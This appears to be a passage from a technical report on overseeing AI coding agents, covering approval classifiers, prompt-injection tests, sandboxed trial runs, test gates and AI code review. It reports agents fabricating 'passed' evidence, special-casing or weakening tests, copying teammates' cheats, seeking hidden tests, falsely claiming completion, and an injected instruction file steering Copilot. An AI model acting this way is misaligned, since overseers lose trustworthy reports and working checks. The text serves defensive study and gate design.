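| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic overeager actions | 9.7% |
| April 2026 | Auto-review | Synthetic prompt injections | 0.7% |
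| August 2026 | Auto mode | 1,053 dangerous commands from the tester study | 11% |
| August 2026 | Auto mode | Synthetic attacks by Apollo Research | 7% |

The dangerous actions differ between the auto mode rows, so the drop from 17% to 7% doesn't show a steady improvement. Of the figures here, only the 17% covers actions that agents actually attempted during work. It is based on about nine misses in 52, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%.

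Better evidence of progress comes from Apollo Research, a British AI safety company that inserted attacks into real coding sessions. Anthropic used some of the attacks to improve the classifier, and Apollo then retested it with others that Anthropic had never seen. The miss rate across both sets of attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Among the unseen attacks, the classifier caught about half of those it had previously missed and missed about 2% of those it had previously caught.

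The 0.7% miss rate for auto-review covers only attacks that run code from outside, steal secrets or upload data. When Trębacz and colleagues also included destructive deletions and tampering, the reviewer missed 9.8%, though they judged many of the extra misses too minor to block.

Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to compare the two products in July. The firm ran 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with auto-review. But only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no approver, so the models' own resistance accounts for nearly all of the gap. Auto-review made a larger difference than auto mode did, since 19.03% of attacks succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol with full access. The firm used its own browser connection instead of either company's, and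 OpenAI had released a newer version of auto-review by the time Anthropic published the result.

In another comparison, Anthropic looked at real sessions from May and June that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleted rows in a production database, occurred in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions. A model graded the sessions. Users had chosen their own mode, so the two groups may also differ in their tasks and habits.

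### Running the command before deciding

An approver that reads only the text of a command can miss what the command will do. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with `make`, a program that runs named sequences of commands that a project keeps in a file called a Makefile. A user asks the agent to remove old build files and compile the program again, and the agent proposes `make clean && make`. In one project, `clean` deletes the `build` folder, which the next step recreates. In another, exactly the same command deletes the source code and the project's whole history.

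Auto mode covers part of this gap. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the classifier can judge the script because its text appears among the agent's actions. The text of a Makefile that was already in the project does not appear there, so the classifier cannot judge its contents.

Wu, Chen and colleagues built Caper to decide from what a command does:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
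2. It runs the command there with the network off, records the command's requests to the kernel, and holds the output back from the agent.
3. It condenses that record into a short report of files changed, connections attempted and credentials read, with extracts showing what changed in small text files. The median report is under a kilobyte, from a raw record of about 62.
4. A model compares the report with what the user asked for.
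5. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the result and releases the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

In one test, a user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Auto mode allowed the command. Caper's report showed the database shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approving model blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script, which left the tables intact.

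The researchers compared approvers on two benchmarks. SABER has 682 development tasks in which a careless agent can leak, delete or weaken something. YoloFS-Ext has 102 tasks that hide the harm inside a tool the user asks the agent to run. Each of these has a safe twin with the same request and command but a harmless tool.

| Approver | SABER tasks ending in harm | YoloFS-Ext tasks ending in harm | Safe twins blocked |
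|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 71.6% | – |
| Auto mode with a substitute model | 14.8% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

The auto mode row shows results for Claude Code's own rules and two-stage classifier, but with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna behind the classifier instead of Anthropic's default, Claude Sonnet 5. The agent was a third company's model, GLM-5.3-Flash. The product as sold might therefore do better or worse. Caper used the same approving model, so the difference between the middle rows comes from the method. A stronger model would also struggle with two identical command lines, unless it refused both.

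YoloFS-Ext tests only hidden harm, so 62.7% is not a rate to expect in ordinary work. Caper also leads on SABER, where the harm is more varied, but by a smaller margin. Each system attempted each task once.

A further experiment tested Caper's approving model without the report of observed effects. Given only the full conversation, the model let 17.6% of the YoloFS-Ext tasks end in harm and blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model was asked to predict the effects from the command and the files it used, harm fell to 3.9%, lower than with Caper itself, but false blocks stayed at 61.8%. A strict enough model can therefore prevent most of the harm without running anything, but few engineers would keep an approver that also blocks so many safe commands.

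The timing of the observation also matters. YoloFS, an earlier system, shows the agent what changed after each command and relies on it to undo any damage. The agent did so in 66 of the 102 dangerous tasks, and the other 35.3% ended in harm. On SABER, YoloFS, at 21.2%, did slightly worse than no approval at all, because the agent cannot recall a credential once it has been sent.

Caper adds little delay. Approval took a median of 3.2 seconds, about the same as without the report, and the sandbox added half a second to each allowed command. A rollback restores files in the container, but it cannot recall an email or undo a change to a remote service, so the trial run has to stay offline or use stand-ins for remote services. A program that depends on the time or its environment may also behave differently on a later run. Neither benchmark included an attacker who knew about Caper and tried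 to get around it.

### Ten dangerous actions in ten thousand

These error rates are hard to interpret without knowing how rare dangerous actions are. Suppose an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them dangerous. Its approver misses 17% of the dangerous actions and blocks 0.4% of the safe ones, the rates Anthropic published in March.

- **Misses:** 10 × 0.17 = 1.7 dangerous actions get through.
- **False blocks:** 9,990 × 0.004 ≈ 40 harmless actions stop.

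The approver also correctly blocks 8.3 dangerous actions, so roughly one in six of its approximately 48 blocks is correct. An engineer who checks the blocked actions will mostly find harmless commands and may be tempted to loosen the rules. If only one action in 10,000 were dangerous, about one in 50 of the same approver's blocks would be correct.

Using only the quick first stage of auto mode, with its 6.6% miss rate and 8.5% false-block rate, would cut the misses to 0.7 but raise the false blocks to about 850. That many would be intolerable if each one interrupted a person. In auto mode, a false block usually leads to just one retry, because the agent is told the reason and tries something else.

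The calculation combines two rates that Anthropic measured on different datasets. The miss rate comes from 52 dangerous actions that its staff picked out of real sessions, and the false-block rate from 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees. The frequency of ten dangerous actions in 10,000 is an assumption. Given the confidence interval for the miss rate, the 1.7 missed actions could be anywhere between about one and three.

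### Which actions still deserve a person

A person who had to approve all 10,000 actions would face far more prompts than it took for the testers' catch rate to fall to 5%. The same person might do much better with a dozen requests a week, so designers need to choose which few requests a person should review.

Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Those changes have effects that restoring a snapshot cannot undo, and even a 7% miss rate is high when one miss can delete customers' data. Developers seem to agree, since 65% of those surveyed by Wu and colleagues wanted the agent to check with them before it changed critical, production or security-sensitive code.

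Unclear instructions are another good reason to ask, and 57% wanted a check there too. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from misjudging what the user had consented to, which only the user really knows. When someone says "clean up the branches", asking which ones takes a few seconds and means the model doesn't have to guess.

Teams can enforce these choices with settings. In Claude Code, an ask rule forces a prompt for a matching command even in auto mode, and a deny rule blocks it in every mode. Anthropic says the classifier also applies instructions given in the conversation, such as "wait until I review before deploying". Those instructions can disappear when Claude Code condenses a long conversation, so a rule is more reliable for important restrictions.

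Keeping routine requests away from people matters just as much. If a harmless command keeps triggering reviews, OpenAI recommends adjusting the sandbox to allow it, for example by adding one scratch directory or permitting one exact test command. Teaching the reviewer to approve such requests, or allowing every Python command, would remove much of the protection.

The prompt itself should help the reader decide. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) suggests five things to check before approving:

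- which exact files, account or machine the command touches
- whether it names its target or relies on a broad wildcard
- whether anyone can reverse it
- whether it could print a credential
- whether a read-only command would give the same information

Most prompts leave the engineer to work out a command's effects from its text, though a tool could often report them. An engineer can judge very little from `make migrate` alone, but "deletes three tables from `app.db`; no backup found" would make most people stop. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts show whether the action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it cannot. A report like Caper's could provide much of this information for commands that can run on a copy first. Wu and colleagues list better decisions by users as a hypothesis for future studies to test.

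Refusals and approvals also need a clear scope. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees refused several requests from Codex while debugging. The agent stopped asking and carried on another way, and the interviewee could not tell whether it was still respecting the refusals. A plain deny button doesn't let the user specify whether they mean "don't read my password file" or "don't do anything that needs my password". In Claude Code's auto mode, general permission to force-push does not unblock a force-push unless the user names the branch, and the approval normally covers only that one action.

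## Checking the agent's claims about its work

An agent can stay within every limit on its actions and still end the session with a false report, usually some version of "Done, all tests pass." Several things could be wrong with it:

- The tests never ran, perhaps because the program that runs them crashed first.
- They ran on an earlier version of the code.
- The agent weakened the tests, or wrote code that recognizes them.
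- They ran and passed, but they don't check what the user asked for.

### How often finished work is wrong

In *Confident and Wrong*, Mehta (2026) had four models try to fix 50 bugs from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real GitHub issues. Each model attempted every bug five times. Mehta compared how often a model submitted a patch (a proposed code change) with how often the patch passed the project's tests.

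| Model | Runs that submitted a patch | Runs that fixed the bug |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 97% | 65% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70% | 50% |
| GPT-5 | 100% | 44% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99% | 18% |

Repeating the run would not have exposed many of these failures. On 19 of the 50 bugs, GPT-5 submitted a patch all five times and none worked. The failed patches for one bug closely resembled each other, which suggests that the model misread the problem the same way each time. Asking GPT-5 to explain the bug or write a failing test first barely changed its success rate. When Mehta fixed the bug before the agent started, the models still edited the correct code in 60–90% of runs.

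These models are older, so their rates are a poor guide to current models. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) uses the GPT-5 figures to argue that executed checks should determine whether work moves on, but cautions that the figures come from one author and a limited set of tasks.

Submitting a patch is an implicit claim that the work is finished. *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (Park and Choi, 2026) studied explicit claims, using an agent that repeatedly changed a product for simulated users. The agent claimed an improvement in all 54 cycles, but in 56% of them the measured result stayed the same or got worse. A second model judged the cycles by reading the full text and the changes, but the measured result had got worse in 44% of the cycles it accepted. The judge made no such errors on another task, where it could verify success from the artifact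 itself. The pilot was small, but it suggests that a better judge helps little if it cannot observe the result.

### Tests that never ran, or ran on something else

*When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026) examines 118 repair attempts by two small open models on 31 tasks. In one attempt on Django, a widely used web framework, the agent edited the function that starts Django's commands and used a name it had never imported. Django's test runner calls the same function, so the runner crashed before reaching either requested test. The agent still claimed a fix. When Gao temporarily restored the original function so the tests could start, both failed.

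An agent can invent a result, which, unlike a crash, leaves no error message. *Nidus* (Gorinevski, 2026) describes a system that requires evidence for every finished feature. Agents from three model families helped build it, and during that work an agent filed records marked "passed" for features it had never tested. Gorinevski counts 78 incidents of fabricated evidence but doesn't give the total number of records, so the rate is unknown.

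Nidus now runs the tests and files the evidence in one step. The server computes a digest of the test files itself, and the system rejects evidence from any unregistered source. An agent therefore can't file a passing result without running the tests, as long as the test runner can be trusted.

Stale results are harder to measure. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (2026) reran the test commands that agents had used during their work, this time on the final patches. Of 2,945 patches, 450 (15%) did not pass twice with the same number of passing tests. The benchmark had already counted these patches as correct, so some of the failures may come from a deleted test file or a different environment. For more than half of its 6,724 patches, the study found no separate test command to rerun. A test result is much more useful if it includes the command and the digest of the code it applies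 to.

### Weakened tests and gamed tests

Agents often edit the tests used to check their work. In *Test Coverage Analysis of Agentic Pull Requests* (2026), 1,500 of 4,882 agent pull requests modified existing tests. Many of these edits are surely legitimate, since changing the code's behavior often requires changing its tests, but an agent can also delete a failing assertion instead of fixing the code.

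Telling a model to protect the tests may not be enough. In a case from *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 was instructed to forbid test changes and refused a request to disable a test. The release owner then asked it to approve commenting out only the failing line, and it agreed. The check was faulty, but the decision to remove it belonged to someone else. A file permission that blocked edits to the tests would have prevented both changes.

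An agent can also leave the tests unchanged and write code that recognizes them, for example by returning the expected answer whenever it receives a test's exact input. *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) measured this with programming tasks whose tests no correct solution can pass, so every pass is a cheat. Claude Sonnet 5.5 passed 39 of 180 (21.7%), Opus 5.5 passed 5 of 180 (2.8%) and Haiku 5.5 passed 2 of 120 (1.7%). Every passing solution contained a special case written by the model.

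Sonnet cheated on 43% of the tasks in which one test expected a wrong answer, but on none of those in which the tests contradicted each other. These rates do not apply to ordinary tasks, where an honest solution exists. But real test suites also contain wrong tests, and an agent may cheat to pass them.

When Ghosh asked for a final report, it identified the special case in all 55 cheats studied. Sonnet and Opus never mentioned it unprompted in their 52 cases, mostly because they wrote no visible text. A model that read only the final reports caught all 55 cheats, while fixed rules applied to the recorded actions and files caught 27. Asking the agent "what should I know about this change?" is therefore an easy check, but it depends on the agent disclosing what it did.

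Adding one sentence to the prompt also greatly reduced cheating. On 60 of the tasks with a wrong expected answer, Sonnet cheated 22 times with the standard prompt. It cheated eight times with a warning that an AI reviewer would read the session, six times with the sentence "This session is recorded", and once with an instruction not to special-case tests, with no drop in its honest passes.

Cheating can also spread between agents. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave 20,111 agents problems with one faulty test and instructions not to game it. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 7% of agents working alone gamed the test. In teams, 33% did so in the first round, before seeing anyone else's work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence telling the teams that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Once agents saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94%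 cheated.

An AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that saw them still cheated. A team running several agents should therefore hide rejected patches from the other agents. It should also give agents a permitted way to report a faulty test. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the test that way in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every model tested searched for the finished fix or the hidden tests, mostly on the hardest problems. Both therefore have to be kept out of the agent's reach.

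### Passing tests that miss the requirement

Another of Gao's Django cases involved no cheating. Programs often hold output in a buffer, and a flush sends it on at once. The task was to make explicit flushing work on one of Django's output objects, but two attempts added a flush to every write and left the explicit command doing nothing. The patch passed because the official test writes some text, flushes, writes again and then checks whether a flush happened at any point. The patch also crashed on outputs that accept text but have no flush command, which had worked before.

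Claims that code got faster are especially easy to accept on the wrong evidence, because ordinary tests pass whether or not it did. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) reran 30 merged performance fixes written by agents. Eighteen met the study's standard for achieving the claimed speedup, three improved speed less than claimed, and nine showed no significant gain or made the code slower. Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs that no test covered. Of the wider set of 1,262 performance fixes, only 11% came with a performance test or benchmark.

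Maintainers, the people responsible for a project's code, reject many AI-written patches that pass tests. In *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the evaluation organization METR, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written patches without knowing who wrote each one. The maintainers were strict, accepting only 68% of the human-written patches that their projects had actually merged. After adjusting for this, they would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the benchmark's tests. Some objections were about style, but others were that the patch did not solve the problem or broke other code. The agents were from 2024 and 2025 and had no chance to respond to feedback, so current rejection rates may well be lower.

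Tests can be too strict as well. *SWE-sweep* (2026) gives examples of tests that require the exact wording of an error message, or call a helper function that only the original fix introduced. An equally good fix would fail both. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* describes the same problem in tests that developers wrote to validate one change. A gate that uses such tests will block sound work and may push agents to game the tests.

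### Fixing the criteria before the work starts

Most of these failures are easier to prevent if the team settles what counts as success before the agent starts. The baseline is the set of requirements, acceptance criteria and policy that the team fixes before verification begins. A practical procedure looks like this:

1. Write criteria that a machine can check. Jarmak rejects any criterion that says only that a result "works correctly", and instead names the command to run, the expected result, the files it must produce and a time limit. For the temperature sensor's web service, one criterion might be that a request for a known device returns its latest reading in degrees Celsius, and a request for an unknown device returns an error.
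2. Store the official tests and criteria where the agent cannot write. The agent can add tests of its own, but the gate runs the protected copy. If the agent finds a mistake in an official test, it reports the mistake to the test's owner. Any correction creates a new baseline, and the checks start again.
3. Run the checks in a clean environment that another system controls. Jarmak separates the agent, which proposes a change, from the controller that runs it and the controller that releases it. Ghosh copies the agent's files only after its container has stopped, so the agent can't alter them while the checks are running.
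4. Count missing results as failures. A test runner can report success after finding no tests, and a skipped test has checked nothing. The gate should know which tests to expect and compare that list with the results.
5. Keep some tests hidden. They should come from the requirements, not from one person's solution, or they will reject good alternatives. Detailed feedback from them gradually reveals their contents, so the team needs to replace them from time to time.

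The list of expected tests has to exist before the run. In *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026), the researchers used a signed list to commit to 30 simulated transactions in advance. When they withheld one result, the verifier returned "inconclusive" instead of a pass. Without the list, the other 29 results would have looked complete.

Sometimes the checking system breaks, for example when a server runs out of disk space. The change still cannot proceed, but Jarmak recommends recording the breakage separately from failed checks, because it isn't evidence that the code is wrong. However, the agent may have caused the breakage, as in Gao's crashed test runner. If a file that the agent was supposed to produce is missing or unreadable, that should count against the agent's work.

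### What each kind of evidence can establish

The kinds of evidence below are listed roughly from weakest to strongest, but a strong method applied to the wrong question can be less useful than a simple test of the right one.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's report | What the agent says it did, sometimes including its shortcuts | Whether any of it is true |
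| Tests the agent wrote | The code matches the agent's understanding of the request | Whether the agent understood it |
| Independent tests | The code handles the chosen cases as the requirements say | Every other case |
| Randomized tests, with mutation testing of the suite | No failure appeared across many inputs, and the tests detect small planted errors | Rare inputs, and errors unlike the planted ones |
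| Machine-checked proof | The code meets a written specification for every input covered | Whether the specification is right, and whether its assumptions hold |

Tests that the agent writes are still useful because another system can rerun them, but the same misunderstanding can shape both the code and its tests. A quick way to check a new test is to run it on the old code. If a test for a bug passes while the bug is still there, passing it later is not evidence that the fix works.

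Randomized testing generates many inputs and checks each result against a general rule. It can also compare the new program's results with those of a trusted older version, which is called differential testing. Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small changes to working code, such as replacing "less than" with "greater than", and runs the tests on each altered copy. If every test passes on a copy whose behavior has changed, the tests don't adequately check that behavior.

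Stronger tests can reject many patches that passed earlier ones. Jarmak describes how Yu and colleagues (2026) wrote plausible but wrong patches for benchmark tasks and built tests to reject them. The new tests rejected 19.71% of the patches that had previously passed, and the top score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. Patches that pass the new tests may still contain errors that those tests don't check for.

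A proof can cover every input, which no finite set of tests can do for most programs. The developer writes a specification, which states precisely what the code must do. A program called a proof checker then verifies each step of the argument that the code meets the specification. This doesn't catch mistakes in the specification itself. For example, if the specification only requires the temperature function to return a number between −40 and 125, a function that always returns 20 meets it, and a proof that it does would be valid.

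A better specification would require the result to match the formula in the sensor's data sheet. The proof would then rule out a constant answer and any arithmetic mistake in the conversion. It would still depend on the data sheet being right and the raw number coming from the correct pin, and confirming both takes a test on the physical device.

Nidus checks every commit against a set of formal rules, but Gorinevski acknowledges that these cover only what someone has written down and that a rule can itself be wrong. When Gorinevski removed 49 elements from a test project one at a time, the system rejected 32 of the removals. It accepted the removal of all five connectors, which describe how data moves between components, because no rule required them to exist. Ten of the other 12 removals it accepted were of rules, which the test project, unlike the real one, did not protect.

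### Planting defects to measure the gate

Gorinevski's experiment is a small example of a method that works for any gate. A team measures the gate's miss rate by planting defects in artifacts known to be sound, and its false-block rate by making harmless changes, such as renaming a variable.

It is hard to choose defects for testing a gate without favoring the gate, because a person who wrote the checks will tend to plant the mistakes they already had in mind. Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026), in *Bounded Loops*, planted defects with a program that made mechanical edits and had no access to the checks. They also asked five AI agents to write subtler defects, showing them the purpose of each task but not its check. The edit itself determined whether an artifact counted as defective, so nobody could drop a case because the gate had missed it.

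One study examined the gates for a catalogue of 69 automated tasks, most of which it could test with mechanical edits, and found 47 defects in gates that had already passed review and shipped. One gate checked that a set of accounts balanced, but it accepted an empty ledger because zero equals zero, so an agent could have passed by deleting every entry. Another was supposed to catch invented legal citations, but it looked only for patterns taken from its list of real ones, so it never examined invented citations that didn't fit those patterns.

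In 84 of 233 cases, the gate reported that it could not run, usually because the planted defect had left a file empty or malformed. Those cases were left out of the count, which made the miss rate look lower than it was.

After repairs, the gates missed none of 209 planted defects, which puts the miss rate for defects of that kind below about 1.8% with 95% confidence. When Bhardwaj and colleagues then tested the same gates on new kinds of defects, the gates missed 23.3%. The earlier result had mostly shown that they had fixed every problem the old set of defects could reveal. Sample size also matters, because no misses among only 20 planted defects would give an upper limit of 16% by the same method.

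If a team adds a model as a second judge and requires every change to pass both the model and the fixed checks, the model cannot raise the miss rate, however badly it judges. It can raise the false-block rate, so the team has to keep measuring both rates. If passing either one is enough, the model can let through changes that the fixed checks would have blocked.

Teams should repeat the measurement whenever the tests, tools or agent's model change. The defects they use should include some that nobody has used to improve the gate, as well as real defects that reached users. Gates that look for a lower success rate or more failures in usage data need a slightly different test. *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation* (2026) describes splitting data from one unchanged version into two halves and comparing them, so that any alarm is false. The gate in that system had only enough traffic to detect large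 regressions.

### An illustrative example

Suppose a team wants to measure how well the gate on its temperature service works (all numbers here are invented). The team plants 60 defects in copies of sound changes and prepares 100 harmless changes. It runs both groups through the existing tests, then again with hidden tests added. To estimate the effect on real work, it assumes that the agent submits 500 changes a quarter, 100 of them defective.

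| | Existing tests | With hidden tests |
|---|---|---|
| Planted defects missed | 9 of 60 (15%) | 3 of 60 (5%) |
| Harmless changes blocked | 4 of 100 (4%) | 6 of 100 (6%) |
| Expected defects let through per quarter | 15 | 5 |
| Expected sound changes blocked per quarter | 16 | 24 |

The hidden tests would stop ten more defective changes but cause eight more false blocks. That is probably worthwhile if a false block takes up ten minutes of an engineer's time and a defect gives customers wrong temperatures. The sample is small, though. With nine misses in 60, the 95% confidence interval for the first miss rate is about 8% to 26%.

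The next quarter, a colleague who has not seen the gate plants 30 defects of new kinds, such as readings with the wrong time zone and old readings that the service presents as current. The gate misses nine of them (30%). If the real defects resembled these, about 30 of the 100 would get through instead of five. The team writes tests for time zones and stale readings, and asks for a different set of defects the quarter after that.

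## Reviewing and merging the change

Once a change passes its tests, a person or a model has to decide whether to merge it. A reviewer can notice things nobody thought to test for, such as whether the change solves the wrong problem, contradicts another part of the product, or will be hard to maintain. Reviewing also keeps engineers familiar with code they did not write.

Vercel's *Agent responsibly* gives examples of agent-written code that passes tests and then fails in production. One is a database query that scans every row of a table, which is harmless on a test database with fifty rows. Another is a cache (a store of recent results) whose entries never expire, so it grows until the server runs out of memory. A reviewer who knows the production system might spot either mistake. But reviewers used to treat sloppy code as a warning sign, and an agent's mistakes come with a polished description,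 the project's usual style and a reasonable set of tests.

### More changes and fewer readers

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The company reached that goal in the tenth month. Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, and the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61.

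Comparing AI users with non-users would be misleading because the developers chose when to start using AI, and the early adopters were already unusually productive. He and his colleagues instead compared each developer's output before and after starting, and subtracted the change over the same months among coworkers whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI raised output about 1.5-fold. The rest of the doubling came from a rise in everyone's output at once in early 2026, and the data can't show whether AI caused it.

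Total pull requests grew 3.1-fold, but the number of people reviewing them grew only 1.5-fold. The company made up the difference mostly with AI reviewers:

| Share of pull requests with | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Given the growth in volume, these shares imply that the number of pull requests without a written human comment roughly quadrupled.

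The pattern extends beyond one company. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined the repositories of 224 organizations that develop AI. By June 2026, reviewers' comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate for AI-assisted pull requests and to 46% for other pull requests. People also reviewed a smaller share of AI-assisted pull requests than of others, by a median of about eight percentage points.

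Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of the additional code produced with AI tools reaches users. They studied more than 100,000 GitHub developers and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier. They used the earlier year because many developers who appear not to use AI now use it privately. Developers who adopted autocomplete, interactive agents and autonomous agents made 180% more commits, but worked on only 50% more projects and published 30% more releases.

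Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to human bottlenecks, including review. They infer this from how the gains fall at each step, and other explanations are possible. For example, a release can bundle any number of changes, so a team can ship much more code without releasing more often. The data also come mainly from public repositories and contain little information about quality.

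### What reverts fail to measure

At He and colleagues' company, the share of pull requests that were reverts (changes that undo earlier ones) fell slightly, even as people read less of the code. This is somewhat reassuring, because many obviously broken changes would have raised that share.

But a revert happens only if somebody notices a problem, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of patching it. The count therefore excludes undiscovered security holes and code that works but makes the next change harder. The share of pull requests reverted also fell only because all pull requests rose 1.8-fold, while reverts per developer rose 1.4-fold.

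Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, faster than pull requests overall. He and colleagues could not tell whether the fixes addressed old bugs or new ones from AI-written code, though developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. They conclude that quality did not suddenly collapse but that slower damage remains possible. A team can learn more by tracing each production bug to the change that introduced it and recording who or what reviewed that change.

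### AI review at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers reached the limits of human review once most of them were running several agents at a time. Clinton describes the process that the company now uses:

1. While Claude writes code, it also checks for common vulnerabilities. This check has the least independence, because it happens in the same session as the writing.
2. When a pull request opens, several agents review it. Each has one narrow task, a separate context window (the text that a model can take into account at once) and access to records of past incidents.
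3. An agent that reports a bug must write a proof that the finding is valid.
4. Static analysis tools, which scan code without running it, add their own findings.
5. The risk tier of the code determines whether an AI's approval is enough. Some entire codebases always need a person's approval.
6. People check a sample of the automated approvals, weighted toward riskier changes.

A new AI reviewer starts in shadow mode, where it posts comments for people to approve but cannot approve changes itself. The security team also tries to sneak malicious changes past it, much as defects are planted in code to measure a test suite.

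Clinton's claim that narrow reviewers "do not share biases and blindspots" is too strong if they all run on the same model. Separate contexts keep one reviewer's misreading from influencing the next, but every reviewer could still miss a kind of flaw that the model tends to overlook. *The End of Code Review* (2026), which argues that agents should replace human inspection, acknowledges a similar risk when one model family both writes and reviews the code. It recommends requiring agreement among several reviewers, potentially based on different models.

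The share of Anthropic's pull requests that receive substantive review comments rose from 16% to 54%. This shows that reviewers have more to contribute, but it doesn't measure how many defects they miss. Anthropic estimates that its automated review would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, all of which the earlier process had let through. The automated review is useful, but about two thirds of those bugs would still have reached users, so review cannot be the last safeguard.

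### Letting AI approve the merge

Commenting on a change is a modest role for a model. Several companies now let one give the approval that a merge requires.

Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents drive over 93% of pull requests in the company's two main codebases, and that AI approves 19% of all pull requests with no human reviewer. Separate agents check whether the description makes sense, whether the code matches it, and whether the logic is right. In a test on old changes, one of these agents flagged a single line of new interface text. Engineers thought the flag was a mistake until they saw that the text contradicted a validation rule elsewhere in the code. The system does not approve large pull requests, so engineers have to split them, and any engineer can still ask for a human review.

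Intercom reports that downtime from breaking changes fell 35% while deployments doubled. That is encouraging, but the company changed many things at once. It also reports that AI-written backend code had a revert rate of 0.53%, compared with 5.39% for human-written code. These rates are grouped by who wrote the code rather than who approved it, and engineers may give agents the easier jobs.

Vercel's *58% of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review* describes a more informative trial, in which a model labels each pull request as high or low risk and low-risk ones can merge without human review. None of the 671 that skipped review was later reverted, compared with two of the 513 low-risk ones that people reviewed. That difference could easily be chance, but the revert rate for unreviewed changes is below about 0.6% with 95% confidence. The only rollback linked to an incident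 involved a change that the model had labeled high-risk and a person had approved.

The trial supports the claim that people rarely prevent a revert by reading changes to styling or documentation. Vercel goes beyond that evidence in calling mandatory review "already theater" on the grounds that about half of its reviews had produced no comments. The model also marked only 92% of security changes as high-risk, so the other 8% could have merged unread unless another rule caught them.

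In September 2026, this option became available to many more teams. As GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) explains, an approval from Copilot can now count toward the number that a repository requires. The feature is a public preview with several limits:

- It is off by default, and administrators can control it for an enterprise, an organization or a single repository.
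- Repository administrators can choose which file paths Copilot may approve.
- If someone pushes new commits, GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval, as it would a person's.
- Every Copilot review includes an assessment of whether the change is ready, but the assessment alone doesn't count as an approval.

According to GitHub, Copilot takes its review instructions from the branch under review, not from the shared version. This lets a team test new instructions, but an agent or an attacker could also add a line to a pull request telling Copilot to ignore a certain folder when reviewing it. Teams can prevent this by excluding instruction files such as `AGENTS.md` from the paths that Copilot may approve and requiring a named team to approve them, using the rule introduced in GitHub's *Required review by specific teams now available in rulesets* (2025).

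### What AI reviewers miss

The companies' own figures mostly cover changes that went well. Outside researchers have measured the misses more directly.

*CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 174 pull requests that had introduced a known bug into open-source Python projects. The best reviewer found about a third of the bugs. With a step for critiquing their own reviews, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5-mini did better on high-severity bugs, finding 46% and 49%. Google's Gemini Code Assist found only 8.1% of all the bugs, although the judges rated 78% of its comments as useful, which is a good reason not to judge a reviewer by its comments. The paper recommends using these tools to assist human reviewers, not to gate merges.

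Zhang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, turned problems raised by human reviewers into tests. They then had a coding agent revise the code according to an AI's review and ran the tests on the result. Claude Code, Codex, Devin and the open-source PR-Agent together solved only about 40% of the tasks. The tools' reviews often raised different concerns from the human ones.

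Neither benchmark shows whether AI or people review better, because they are biased in opposite directions. The first includes only bugs that had got past whatever review the project did, so people scored zero on it by construction, while the second includes only problems that people had found. Together they suggest that AI reviewers find some problems that people miss but overlook many that people find, which is a good reason to use both on important code. The models in the first benchmark are older than those that companies now use, and most worked in simple setups, so current products may well do better.

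Reviewers can also reject correct code. In *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026), a coding agent that could run code judged 300 small programs. It accepted none of the 157 buggy ones but rejected 26 of the 143 correct ones (18%). A pull request is much harder to judge than a short function with a clear specification, so an agent is unlikely to catch every bug in real work.

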